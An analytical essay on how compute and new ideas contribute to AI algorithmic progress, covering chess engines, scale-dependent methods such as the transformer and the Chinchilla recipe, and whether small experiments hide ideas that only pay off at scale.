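*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites a review which found that new versions of a single program for linear optimisation brought speed-ups of more than 1,000 times between 1988 and 1995. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes one release of a program for integer problems (those where some answers must be whole numbers) that was almost ten times faster than the previous version. Much of that gain came from adding older mathematical theory to the program, under the heading "Mining Theoretical Backlog". The useful ideas existed before anybody implemented them well, and the gain did not depend on faster hardware.

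### Computing power as the main cause

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, reach a conclusion much closer to the pacing claim. They report that computing power explains 88% of the improvement in chess, 49% in Go, 73–94% in weather forecasting, 87% in predicting the shapes of proteins and 85% in oil exploration. The protein figure rests on only five systems, and the oil figure covers only BP because the team had too little reliable data on three other companies.

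They compared systems from different years by fitting a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, without swapping programs between machines. The percentages are the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. Suppose computing power doubled every year, and programmers also found ideas worth 30 rating points a year on any machine. The ratings would fall on a perfect line, and this method would attribute 100% of the gain to computing power.

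Thompson and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing changes between successive systems instead of their overall levels. The share then fell to 24% in Go and 3% in chess. They point out that this test is strict, because designers may need time to take full advantage of a new machine. That is a fair defence, but the work designers do during that delay is the adaptation that Christiano wanted to separate out. Thompson and colleagues credit it to hardware, by counting computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

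There is better evidence that more computing power improves results. The US weather agency tests whether a bigger computer would help by letting its forecasting programs run for longer than usual, which holds the software fixed, as hippke's test did. hippke's early figures imply that Stockfish 8 gained about 170 rating points for each tenfold increase in speed between the 486 and a modern computer, while Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 242 points across different chess programs. Some of the difference probably comes from software that improved alongside the machines. But Thompson and colleagues' data also go back to 1957, when computers were very slow, and any program gains more from extra speed on a very slow computer.

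The disagreement is largely about how to credit the gains that depend on both hardware and software. Thompson and colleagues credit these gains to hardware, and the SAT averages don't assign them to either. The test by hippke ran new software on old machines, so it leaves out most of what the software gained by being designed for faster computers.

### What the old machines could not have found

Chess may be a poor guide to AI in general. One commenter on Christiano's post objected that chess progressed steadily for so long because it never had a huge breakthrough, only many small tricks specific to the game. In other fields, one paper can make an impossible task easy, and in some the first obvious method was already close to the best. Chess also has a fixed goal, whereas researchers in 1990 could not have measured their progress towards a system like today's language models. Christiano replied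 that evidence from several fields would still be somewhat informative about the returns to research on neural networks.

A more serious problem for these experiments is that new programs contain knowledge that took large amounts of compute to find. This is obvious for neural programs. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, Stockfish 14 learned from billions of positions that the Leela project supplied, and Stockfish 16 dropped its hand-written rules for judging positions altogether. *Stockfish NNUE* reports that adding a neural network in 2020 roughly halved the search speed but still made the program at least 80 points stronger. An old computer might be able to run such a network, but it could not have played the games needed to train it.

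Stockfish 8 has the same problem to a smaller degree. Tables of perfect endgame play take enormous calculations to produce, but they explain little of its lead. *Useful data*, a collection of Stockfish test results, puts their value at about 16 points. But its programmers also tested their changes by playing games, typically tens of thousands to measure a small difference accurately. By hippke's speed figures, a test that takes one day on a fast desktop processor of 2021 would take about a year and a half on a Pentium III from 1999.

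Programmers in the 1990s could still have found the larger improvements, because the number of test games needed to detect an improvement falls with the square of its size. Detecting a gain of 50 Elo points takes about a hundredth as many games as detecting a gain of 5. A program with only the larger improvements would have been weaker than Stockfish 8, and nobody has tested whether it would have beaten Kasparov while running on a 486.

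## Why do some methods win only when computing power is large?

The performance ranking of neural networks can change as computers get faster, as it did for the SAT solvers. Researchers call a method scale-dependent if its advantage over another method changes with the amount of compute. Such a method may look useless in a small test but still be the better choice for a large one. Researchers usually study this with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, training compute or training data.

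### Where two curves cross

A network's error usually falls as training compute grows, but never to zero, because nobody can perfectly predict the next word of a text. The part that more compute can remove is the reducible error. Suppose method A's reducible error is a·C^(−α) and method B's is b·C^(−β), where C is the compute in FLOP. If b is larger than a and β is larger than α, B starts out worse but improves faster. The two errors are equal when C^(β−α) = b/a, so the curves cross at

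C* = (b/a)^(1/(β−α))

The usual measure of B's lead is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If A uses C, then B needs an amount C′ that makes b·C′^(−β) equal to a·C^(−α). Solving for C/C′ gives

gain = (C/C*)^(1−α/β)

If b/a = 2, α = 0.05 and β = 0.07, the crossing is at 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a Rubin GPU at peak speed would do in under a third of a second. When A uses 10¹³ FLOP, the gain is about 0.26, so B needs about four times as much compute to match it. When A uses 10²¹ FLOP, the gain is 50, so B needs only a fiftieth as much.

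The errors differ much less than this. With equal compute, B's reducible error is about 10% higher than A's at 10¹³ FLOP and 24% lower at 10²¹. Doubling A's compute cuts its reducible error by only about 3%, so closing even a small gap in error takes a lot more compute.

The crossing is very hard to predict from results at lower compute. If b were 10% larger, C* would rise by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The size of the gain also depends on which method's budget we hold fixed. If B has the 10²¹ FLOP, A would need about 240 times as much to match it, rather than 50 times. Christiano's two chess matches can give different answers for the same reason.

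### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of how much the methods behind language models have improved. They fitted a scaling law to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, with extra terms that let each weight and each piece of training text count for more every year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, but they call this a naive extrapolation and observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

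Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the inventions behind this number in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised). In a transformer with 3.6 million weights, they swapped one component at a time for an alternative and measured how much each swap changed the compute needed to reach a fixed error.

Most of the savings were small. Rotary encoding, a newer way of marking each word's position, gave a gain of 1.44 over the 2017 method. AdamW, now the usual rule for adjusting the weights, gave a gain of 1.67 over a simpler rule. Rescaling the numbers before each step of the network instead of afterwards gave a gain of 1.87. The choice of schedule for changing the learning rate during training made less than 5% difference.

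The savings also overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates for four changes made after the original transformer gives a predicted 3.55-fold gain, but reversing all four together showed only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run far worse than a Model T because its parts do not fit together. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave a combined 7.9-fold gain at this small scale. Adding estimates from other research for better data and other changes they could not test raised the total to only about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

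They then trained networks of many sizes, with up to 20.5 million weights for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. As compute (C) grew, the reducible error fell as C^(−0.067) for the LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for the modern transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one error threshold and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of −0.089, so later refinements barely changed the exponent.

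An LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the stricter threshold, according to the fitted curves. That is probably several times more than any LSTM in the study used, so even the 29-fold figure seems to be partly extrapolated.

### A mistake that grew with the budget

The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger network and more training text. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a network with N weights trained on D tokens needs about C = 6ND FLOP. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any extra compute for a bigger network, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that N and D should grow at about the same rate. People call their recipe Chinchilla, after the model they trained with it.

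Gundlach and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla formula for error is correct and use it to score both recipes. For a budget of 10²² FLOP, their equations give:

| | Kaplan | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 41 billion | 5 billion |
| Training tokens | 40 billion | 320 billion |
| Reducible error | 0.54 | 0.45 |

At 10²² FLOP, a network that followed the Chinchilla recipe could match one that followed the Kaplan recipe with less than a third of the compute, a 3.4-fold gain. By the same equations, the gain is only 1.1-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.2-fold at 10²⁰, but about 18-fold at 10²⁴. On these assumptions the Kaplan recipe is never better, but it is almost as good when compute is small. Later researchers traced its error to the small networks Kaplan's team tested, the weights the team left out of its count, and a warm-up period that was the same length for every network.

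*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, suggests that the correction took so long because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs. If this is right, more compute created the need for the correction and made it possible to discover.

### The 88% figure

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023, and found a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM.

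| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with the Kaplan recipe | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan recipe to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. The study's first version, summarised in MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put their share at 91% but extended the curves to the larger budgets of 2025.

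This changes the meaning of the trend that Ho and colleagues found. If everyone had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger, the methods would seem to improve every year compared with LSTMs, although nobody had invented anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger transformers of one advanced type appears to gain about 63% a year on LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with plain transformers, because its lead over them stays constant.

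The measured rate of progress also depends on the accuracy threshold. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88%, about the best accuracy of the time, halved every 0.67 months.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 88% is a share of the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain, not of the 22,000-fold one, and the reconstruction depends on very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised the first version for "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The extrapolation appears to be even longer than that. The gains in the table seem to be calculated by fixing the transformer's budget and finding how much computing power an LSTM would need to match it. By the fitted curves,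 that is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the study. If we gave the LSTM the 2023 budget instead, switching to a well-balanced transformer would give a gain of about 230-fold, not 1,300-fold.

A small change in slope also has a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the errors at 10¹⁶ FLOP at their measured values, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain, so the estimate of their share is more robust than the estimate of the total.

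The LSTM baseline is a bigger worry. It had one layer, which beat two in the team's tests, but those tests covered only small networks. In training, the LSTM's error signal passed back through at most 32 tokens, while the transformers could use all 128 tokens of a passage. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design, but they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that better settings might shrink the gap or change the slope. The reshaped LSTM that Danieli and colleagues trained with 7 billion weights predicted text slightly better than a transformer of similar size. The shallow slope may therefore be specific to the plain LSTM rather than typical of step-by-step networks.

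Published models do not settle the question either. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain, with a plausible range of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60-fold estimate to them, but that seems to be an older result for translation that Ho's team only cites. Ho's team used the same slope for old and new methods in their main formula, so it could hardly have detected a gain that grows with scale. Formulas that let the slope vary fitted the data about equally well. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Parker Whitfill has also argued that the original estimate of progress could be about ten times too high, which would leave no gap to explain.

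Better training text is a rival explanation. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, now thinks that many of the gains once credited to algorithms came from better data, and notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain, as measured on a set of mostly multiple-choice tests. These gains also overlap, because their combined rate of 1.57-fold a year comes to about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold gain that multiplying them predicts. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models, which can absorb lower-quality text.

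### Gains that do not need scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help by a similar factor at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help little or even do harm at small scale but help a lot when compute is plentiful. The paper puts the transformer in the compute-dependent group, with an estimated 20- to 50-fold gain.

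This estimate is rough because it uses FLOP counts that Vaswani and colleagues calculated from GPU time and an assumed speed. The upper figure also compares a single transformer with an ensemble, a group of networks whose answers are combined. Ensembles use much more computing power for a small gain in accuracy, so the comparison overstates the transformer's advantage.

The team also ran its own tests of five methods, training small language models of two sizes for 50,000 steps each. It classed two methods as compute-dependent. These were sparse attention, which compares each position with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing keys and values. It classed the other three as compute-independent. These included layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, and FlashAttention, which computes ordinary attention faster on a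 GPU.

| Change to the basic model | Gain with about 50 million weights | Gain with about 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the results support their division of methods into compute-dependent and compute-independent. The compute-dependent methods harmed the small model but did almost no harm to the larger one. But the combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size, so that gain hardly looks independent of scale. It is also difficult to tell a trend from chance with only two model sizes.

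Their figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. Both compute-dependent methods ended with a lower error than the basic model, which by the team's own definition means a gain of at least 1, but the reported gains are 0.96 and 0.93. If the error figures are correct, both methods had already overtaken the basic model.

Both studies find that the biggest gains came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, above all the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer brought a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets, not far above the 20- to 50-fold that Sanderson and colleagues give. Both also find that refinements such as rotary encoding each bring less than a doubling.

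Estimates differ for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant twofold gain, while Sanderson and colleagues say the gain depends on compute and estimate it at 7 to 11 times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two scaling studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates 20 times at only 10²⁰ FLOP. If the gain does grow with compute, the scale-dependent share of progress is higher than 88%.

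### Images, and an unequal race

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied a standard transformer to image recognition by cutting each image into square patches and treating the patches as words. A convolutional network has useful assumptions built into its design, including that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer has to learn most of this from examples.

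When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the Vision Transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After training on a private Google collection of 303 million images, one version reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% for a large convolutional network trained on the same collection, and took about a fifteenth of the chip time to train. More data drove this reversal, but the same algebra applies if the number of images replaces computing power, C.

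Hardware also influenced the design. Earlier attention-based image networks used special attention patterns that were hard to run efficiently on accelerators. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the standard transformer, partly so they could reuse the fast code already written for language models.

Many researchers came to believe that convolutional networks could not compete at large scale. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, found little evidence for this. Many papers had compared vision transformers with a convolutional design from 2016, and the strongest transformers had been trained with far more compute than any convolutional network. The team trained NFNet, a convolutional design from 2021, on about 4 billion images, tuning only simple settings such as the learning rate. They also estimated how long the leading transformers would take to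 train on the same chip, Google's TPU v4.

| Network | Type | Training time (TPU core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

With equal budgets, there is no visible difference between the NFNet and the vision transformer (ViT). This result depends slightly on the chip, because the NFNet's designers had optimised it for this version of the TPU. On the previous version, the NFNet would need about 250,000 core hours (the paper's figure omits the thousands), compared with 210,000 for ViT-g/14.

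Other work had already narrowed the gap between convolutional networks and transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) showed that a modernised convolutional network could match or beat transformers of similar size, even after training on a large dataset. Better training methods also reduced the amount of data transformers needed. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarises a 2021 study by Steiner and colleagues, who trained more than 50,000 vision transformers. They found that well-tuned data augmentation and regularisation (methods that prevent overfitting), with some extra compute, could replace a tenfold increase in data.

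Newer comparisons suggest that transformers still struggle with small datasets in some tasks. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a convolutional network clearly beat a transformer of nearly the same size at finding objects in one dataset of aerial and satellite images, but by much less on a larger dataset. *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) describes transformers that needed much longer training than convolutional networks to predict how fluid flows through porous material. But *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) found no significant difference between the two types in average accuracy at recognising objects from fragments of their outlines when both had trained only on ImageNet.

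So the finding that transformers do worse on small datasets has partly held up, but their apparent advantage on huge ones came mostly from unequal tuning and investment. The same inequality may also have affected the LSTM result. People who still believed in convolutional networks gave them modern training and large budgets, but very few did the same for LSTMs after 2017.

### Dividing the credit

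If a method's gain grows with compute, credit for progress can't be divided neatly between compute and ideas. Ho and colleagues estimated the split by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement in language models to larger models and datasets, and 5–40% to better methods. This convention is reasonable, but it still has to split gains that required both compute and ideas, such as the half of the SAT solvers' improvement that appeared only when new solvers ran on new machines.

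Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer gave a 77-fold gain over plain LSTMs at 2017 compute budgets and a 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets, even with the wasteful Kaplan recipe. More compute made an existing idea more valuable. If the estimated scaling slopes are right, spending the same money on LSTMs would have achieved far less.

Before 2017, however, researchers seem to have lacked the idea rather than the computing power. The fitted curves cross at about 9 × 10¹² FLOP, but the exact figure means little because it is far below the range of the experiments. The 7.9-fold lead is a more direct measurement, taken at an error threshold that an LSTM reaches with about 10¹⁶ FLOP. The Australian cluster of 2000 could have done this much calculation in about 17 hours. If its owners had also had later training methods, such as AdamW, they could in principle have discovered that transformers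 beat LSTMs at predicting text, 17 years before Google's team published the design.

They might not have been impressed, though. At that threshold, a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely options, so it could not have written a sensible paragraph.

Forethought argues that more compute also makes scale-dependent ideas easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat a well-tuned LSTM by an obvious margin. This supports a weaker version of the pacing claim, in which compute limits how long a good idea can go unrecognised once somebody tries it at scale, but does not determine when somebody will think of the idea.

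## What do small experiments hide from researchers with little computing power?

When a method's advantage depends on compute, a small test can give a false negative, where a good idea loses and the researcher drops it. It can also give a false positive, where an idea wins but loses its advantage in a larger test.

False positives from small experiments tend to be discovered, because someone publishes the good result and other people try the method on bigger models and report disappointing results. A false negative usually leaves nothing to publish, so nobody else can check it. It is discovered only if someone returns to the idea with more compute, or if researchers also train the rejected methods at full size, which defeats the purpose of a small test. So nobody knows how many good ideas small tests have eliminated.

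A survey gives slight evidence of experiments that went unreported. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked first authors how many GPUs they had used. They could compare the answer with the published figure for 140 papers, and the answer was higher for 65 and lower for 21. Respondents suggested that some of the extra GPUs had run experiments they left out of their papers. Some of those experiments presumably failed, but the survey doesn't show which of those failures would have succeeded on a larger model.

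### Three weeks of training in 1993

The design that performs best on a small part of the data may not be the best on all of it. *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories, 1993) considers a laboratory with a large database, many candidate designs and too little computer time to train them all on everything. It uses the term "naive search strategy" for training every design on a small part of the data and keeping the best. It illustrates the danger with three designs whose error curves cross. The winner with 10,000 training examples is an inferior choice if the full database has more than 15,000.

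Their alternative was to train each design on several small samples and extend the curve. They assumed that, with l training examples,

test error = a + b/l^α

training error = a − b/l^α

where a is the error that both approach with unlimited data. Adding the two errors gives 2a, and subtracting them gives 2b/l^α, so a few cheap runs are enough to estimate all three unknowns. Suppose a design has a test error of 10% and a training error of 2% with 5,000 examples, and 8% and 4% with 10,000. The sum is 12% both times, so a is 6%. The difference halves when the data doubles, so α is 1. With 60,000 examples, the predicted test error is about 6.3%.

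Cortes and colleagues used the method to compare LeNet, LeCun's network for reading digits, with a new version that could detect more patterns. After training on 12,000 digits, the new version was clearly going to be more accurate, but training it on all 60,000 would take three weeks. From three smaller runs, they predicted that its error would be less than half that of the old network. They then trained it on the full set, and the result agreed well with the prediction. In this case the small test was enough to identify the better network, and they used the curve to decide that the improvement was worth three weeks of computer time.

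### How often do small models pick the wrong winner?

To measure how often small experiments wrongly reject an idea, researchers must also train the rejected ideas at a larger scale. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this for collections of training text. They trained 1,050 language models, using 25 collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three random starts for each combination. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better billion-weight model, judged by ten multiple-choice tests.

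Comparing models with 150 million weights identified the better collection about 80% of the time, against 50% by chance, using roughly 2% of the compute. There are 300 possible pairs of collections, so the small models gave the wrong result for about 60. Many of those pairs were probably close, since repeat runs of the same billion-weight model could differ by a couple of percentage points.

Some of the errors came from how people measure small models. A tiny model rarely answers a hard question correctly, but the probability it assigns to the right answer may already be rising. When Magnusson and colleagues used these probabilities instead of counting correct answers, several tests became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the compute.

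The results of small experiments also depend on training settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), based on more than 20,000 training runs, reports that rankings of training datasets from small models were poor at standard learning rates. At rates below 0.0001, the rankings correlated above 0.92 with those from large models for all three model designs tested.

The better of two training choices can change with quite a small difference in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times a model should see the same scarce text. For a model with 35 million weights, 36 repetitions of text derived from Wikipedia worked better than 24, but 24 worked much better for a model with 80 million weights, perhaps because larger networks memorise repeated text sooner.

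*Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a false negative in which adding genre information made a recommendation system worse in a small training run but significantly better at full scale. Anyone who ran only the small test would have rejected the change. A series of small runs would have shown the disadvantage shrinking, since the effect changed predictably with scale.

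All of these studies compare variations on a standard recipe, and the language models in *DataDecide* have at most a billion weights. No similar count exists for really new designs, where the error rate could be much higher.

### A speed-up that fades, or seems to

AdamW is the usual rule for adjusting a network's weights. Inventors of alternatives often report that theirs reach the same error with half the training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each rule separately on models of 130 to 520 million weights. It then tested a few of the rules at 1.2 billion weights, using settings predicted from the smaller models.

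Much of the reported gain came from poor tuning of AdamW. Many earlier comparisons had copied its learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, and changing that one number made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best rivals, including a rule called Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast at 130 million weights but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Extrapolating the team's fitted curves puts Muon slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion.

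The large test may be the misleading one, although this looks like a typical false positive. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Muon and two similar rules on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. All three kept a lead of about 1.4 times, as long as the team adjusted each rule's settings correctly for each model size.

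How the learning rate should change with network width depends on the optimizer. If the layers become twice as wide, each unit adds up twice as many inputs and an AdamW step of the same size shifts the sum about twice as far, so the learning rate should halve. Muon already scales its steps to suit the whole weight matrix, so its learning rate should stay the same in most layers. The widest network in the test was three times as wide as the narrowest, so applying AdamW's adjustment to Muon would give the widest network a third of the correct learning rate. When Qiu and colleagues tried this, Muon's lead at 1.4 billion weights fell below 1.1.

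Wen and colleagues fitted separate formulas for each rule instead of copying AdamW's adjustment. But they ran a full search at 1.2 billion weights only for AdamW, so slightly wrong settings for Muon could explain part of the decline. The two teams also used different batch sizes and amounts of training text. It is still unclear how much of Muon's advantage fades.

The number of GPUs a group owns can influence the result too. Wen and colleagues discuss a study by Semenov and colleagues in which two refinements of AdamW beat Muon. Wen's team had hardware equivalent to about 12 H100s and used batches of at least 400,000 tokens. Semenov's team seems to have worked mostly with one to eight H100s, and used batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer in its most thorough tests. Small batches give noisier corrections, so the two refinements, which reduce noise, help most there. Wen's team suspects that this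 explains most of the disagreement, in which case two careful groups picked different winners largely because one had more chips.

### Small models are harder to tune

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) blame poor tuning for much of the bad reputation of small tests. They trained transformers with 4 to 268 million weights, using many randomly chosen settings at each size. Only 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character (a measure of prediction error) of the best result at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

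A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has about a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. Reaching 73% with the smaller model takes 16 tries. This difficulty can produce false negatives even when no curves cross. The standard method has had years of tuning, while a new idea may get a handful of tries on a small model, where good settings are hardest to find.

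Lourie and colleagues could not fit a reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 settings per model size. The law was visible with 64 settings and accurate with 256. One GPU can train a model with 4 million weights in less than an hour, so it can finish 256 such runs in under 11 days.

As a test, they re-examined whether a transformer should rescale its numbers before or after each step. The original design did it afterwards, and the field took nearly three years to settle on doing it before. They reached the same conclusion with 1,535 runs on models of up to 134 million weights, which together used about as much computing power as five runs of a model with a billion weights.

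The evidence was less decisive than this sounds. If each design has its own lowest possible error, the fitted curves predict that rescaling afterwards will eventually do better, at sizes the team did not test. If both designs share the same lowest error, the curves predict that rescaling before will remain better. Small runs give poor estimates of that lowest error, so the team gave more weight to results near the sizes it had tested and to the fact that rescaling before was easier to tune. The team also knew in advance which answer the field had accepted.

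### What a ladder of models costs

Large laboratories guard against these mistakes with a ladder, a series of models that increase in size. They train models with the old and new methods at each size, and either retune the settings or transfer them by a rule such as the one Qiu's team used. They then fit a curve to the results instead of relying on a single point. An idea that loses to the old method on the smallest model can remain under consideration if the gap between them narrows as the models grow.

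Fitted curves do not always improve the decision. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting them, and none did better than using the same compute for a ranking at one model size. In *Predictable Scaling*, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026) had more success with changes to Meta's recommendation models. On a smaller model, one cut-down run was enough to rank the changes that mattered. On a model about 35 times larger, estimates from cut-down runs of the effect on click predictions were off by around twice the normal variation between identical runs. Using records of past training to extend each run's learning curve brought the error below that level.

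The method saved 79–88% of the compute, but these tests are small only by Meta's standards. The larger model normally trains on 1,024 workers with H100 GPUs, and the cut-down version still needs about 120 workers.

In a ladder of training runs of increasing size, the largest runs use most of the compute. If the training text grows in proportion to the network, compute grows with the square of the network's size. One run with a billion weights then uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

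In a survey for *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) found that a typical academic could use about four GPUs for days at a time. The table shows how long several sets of experiments would take on four A100s, a GPU common in university data centres, running at 40% of their peak speed.

| Experiments | FLOP | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|
| All the models in the paper that introduced the transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 22 hours |
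| Comparison of two transformer designs by Lourie and colleagues | about 6 × 10²⁰ | 13 days |
| The 75 largest models in *DataDecide* | about 4.5 × 10²² | 2.9 years |
| Scaling experiments for Llama 3 | 6.6 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| Scaling experiments for Chinchilla | 1.05 × 10²³ | 6.7 years |

Barnett supplies the FLOP figures for the transformer, Llama 3 and Chinchilla. The other two figures are rough estimates based on six FLOP per weight per token. The estimate for the comparison of transformer designs also assumes 20 tokens per weight. A university group could repeat the transformer experiments overnight, but it could not build the kind of ladder a leading developer uses to plan a new model.

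### Who can run the larger tests?

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed only 50 academics, whom they reached through social media and personal contacts. 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers, and 17% were training language or vision models from scratch, always with fewer than a billion weights. The larger study by Hao and colleagues had similar results. Among 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, the median number of GPUs was four, and only 13.3% studied training from scratch.

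Good engineering can stretch these resources. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100 GPUs could train it in 41 days with default settings, or 18 days with the best combination of existing techniques. A single training run for a version with 6.9 billion weights would still take 170 days.

Shared national machines help some universities more than others. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), researchers at the top tier of US research universities made up about 71% of the users of these machines between 2014 and 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time.

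Other evidence suggests that compute matters less than this implies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and found that compute was not their main constraint, and that more of them named talent than compute as an important factor. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examines 13,921 papers from leading language-processing conferences. Papers that reported more powerful GPUs had somewhat more citations on several measures, but GPU power explained little of the difference in citations between papers.

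We can learn little about false negatives from either result. People choose projects they can carry out, so a researcher with four GPUs may never feel the need for an experiment that requires 400. The citation study covers only published papers, so it leaves out ideas that researchers dropped after a small test and never published.

### Ideas that began on modest hardware

Many of the ideas in today's language models started in small experiments. Google's team trained all the models in the transformer paper on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. He credits seven of the 36 to universities, including AdamW, FlashAttention and byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into common pieces.

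The transformer is an especially good counterexample because its advantage seems to grow with compute but was already visible on eight GPUs. Small experiments hide the advantage of a scale-dependent idea only if it starts to outperform the alternatives at sizes larger than the researchers can test.

However, Barnett's list contains only ideas that leading developers adopted. If small tests had eliminated every idea whose benefits appear only in large models, the list would look much the same, with many successes on modest machines. It is good evidence that small groups can find important ideas, but weak evidence about how many they miss.

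The experiments behind new ideas are also becoming larger. Barnett finds that the compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. Two changes that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, a mixture-of-experts design and a form of attention that saves memory, each took more than 10²³ FLOP, about 3,000 to 4,000 times as much as the transformer, although DeepSeek might have managed with less.

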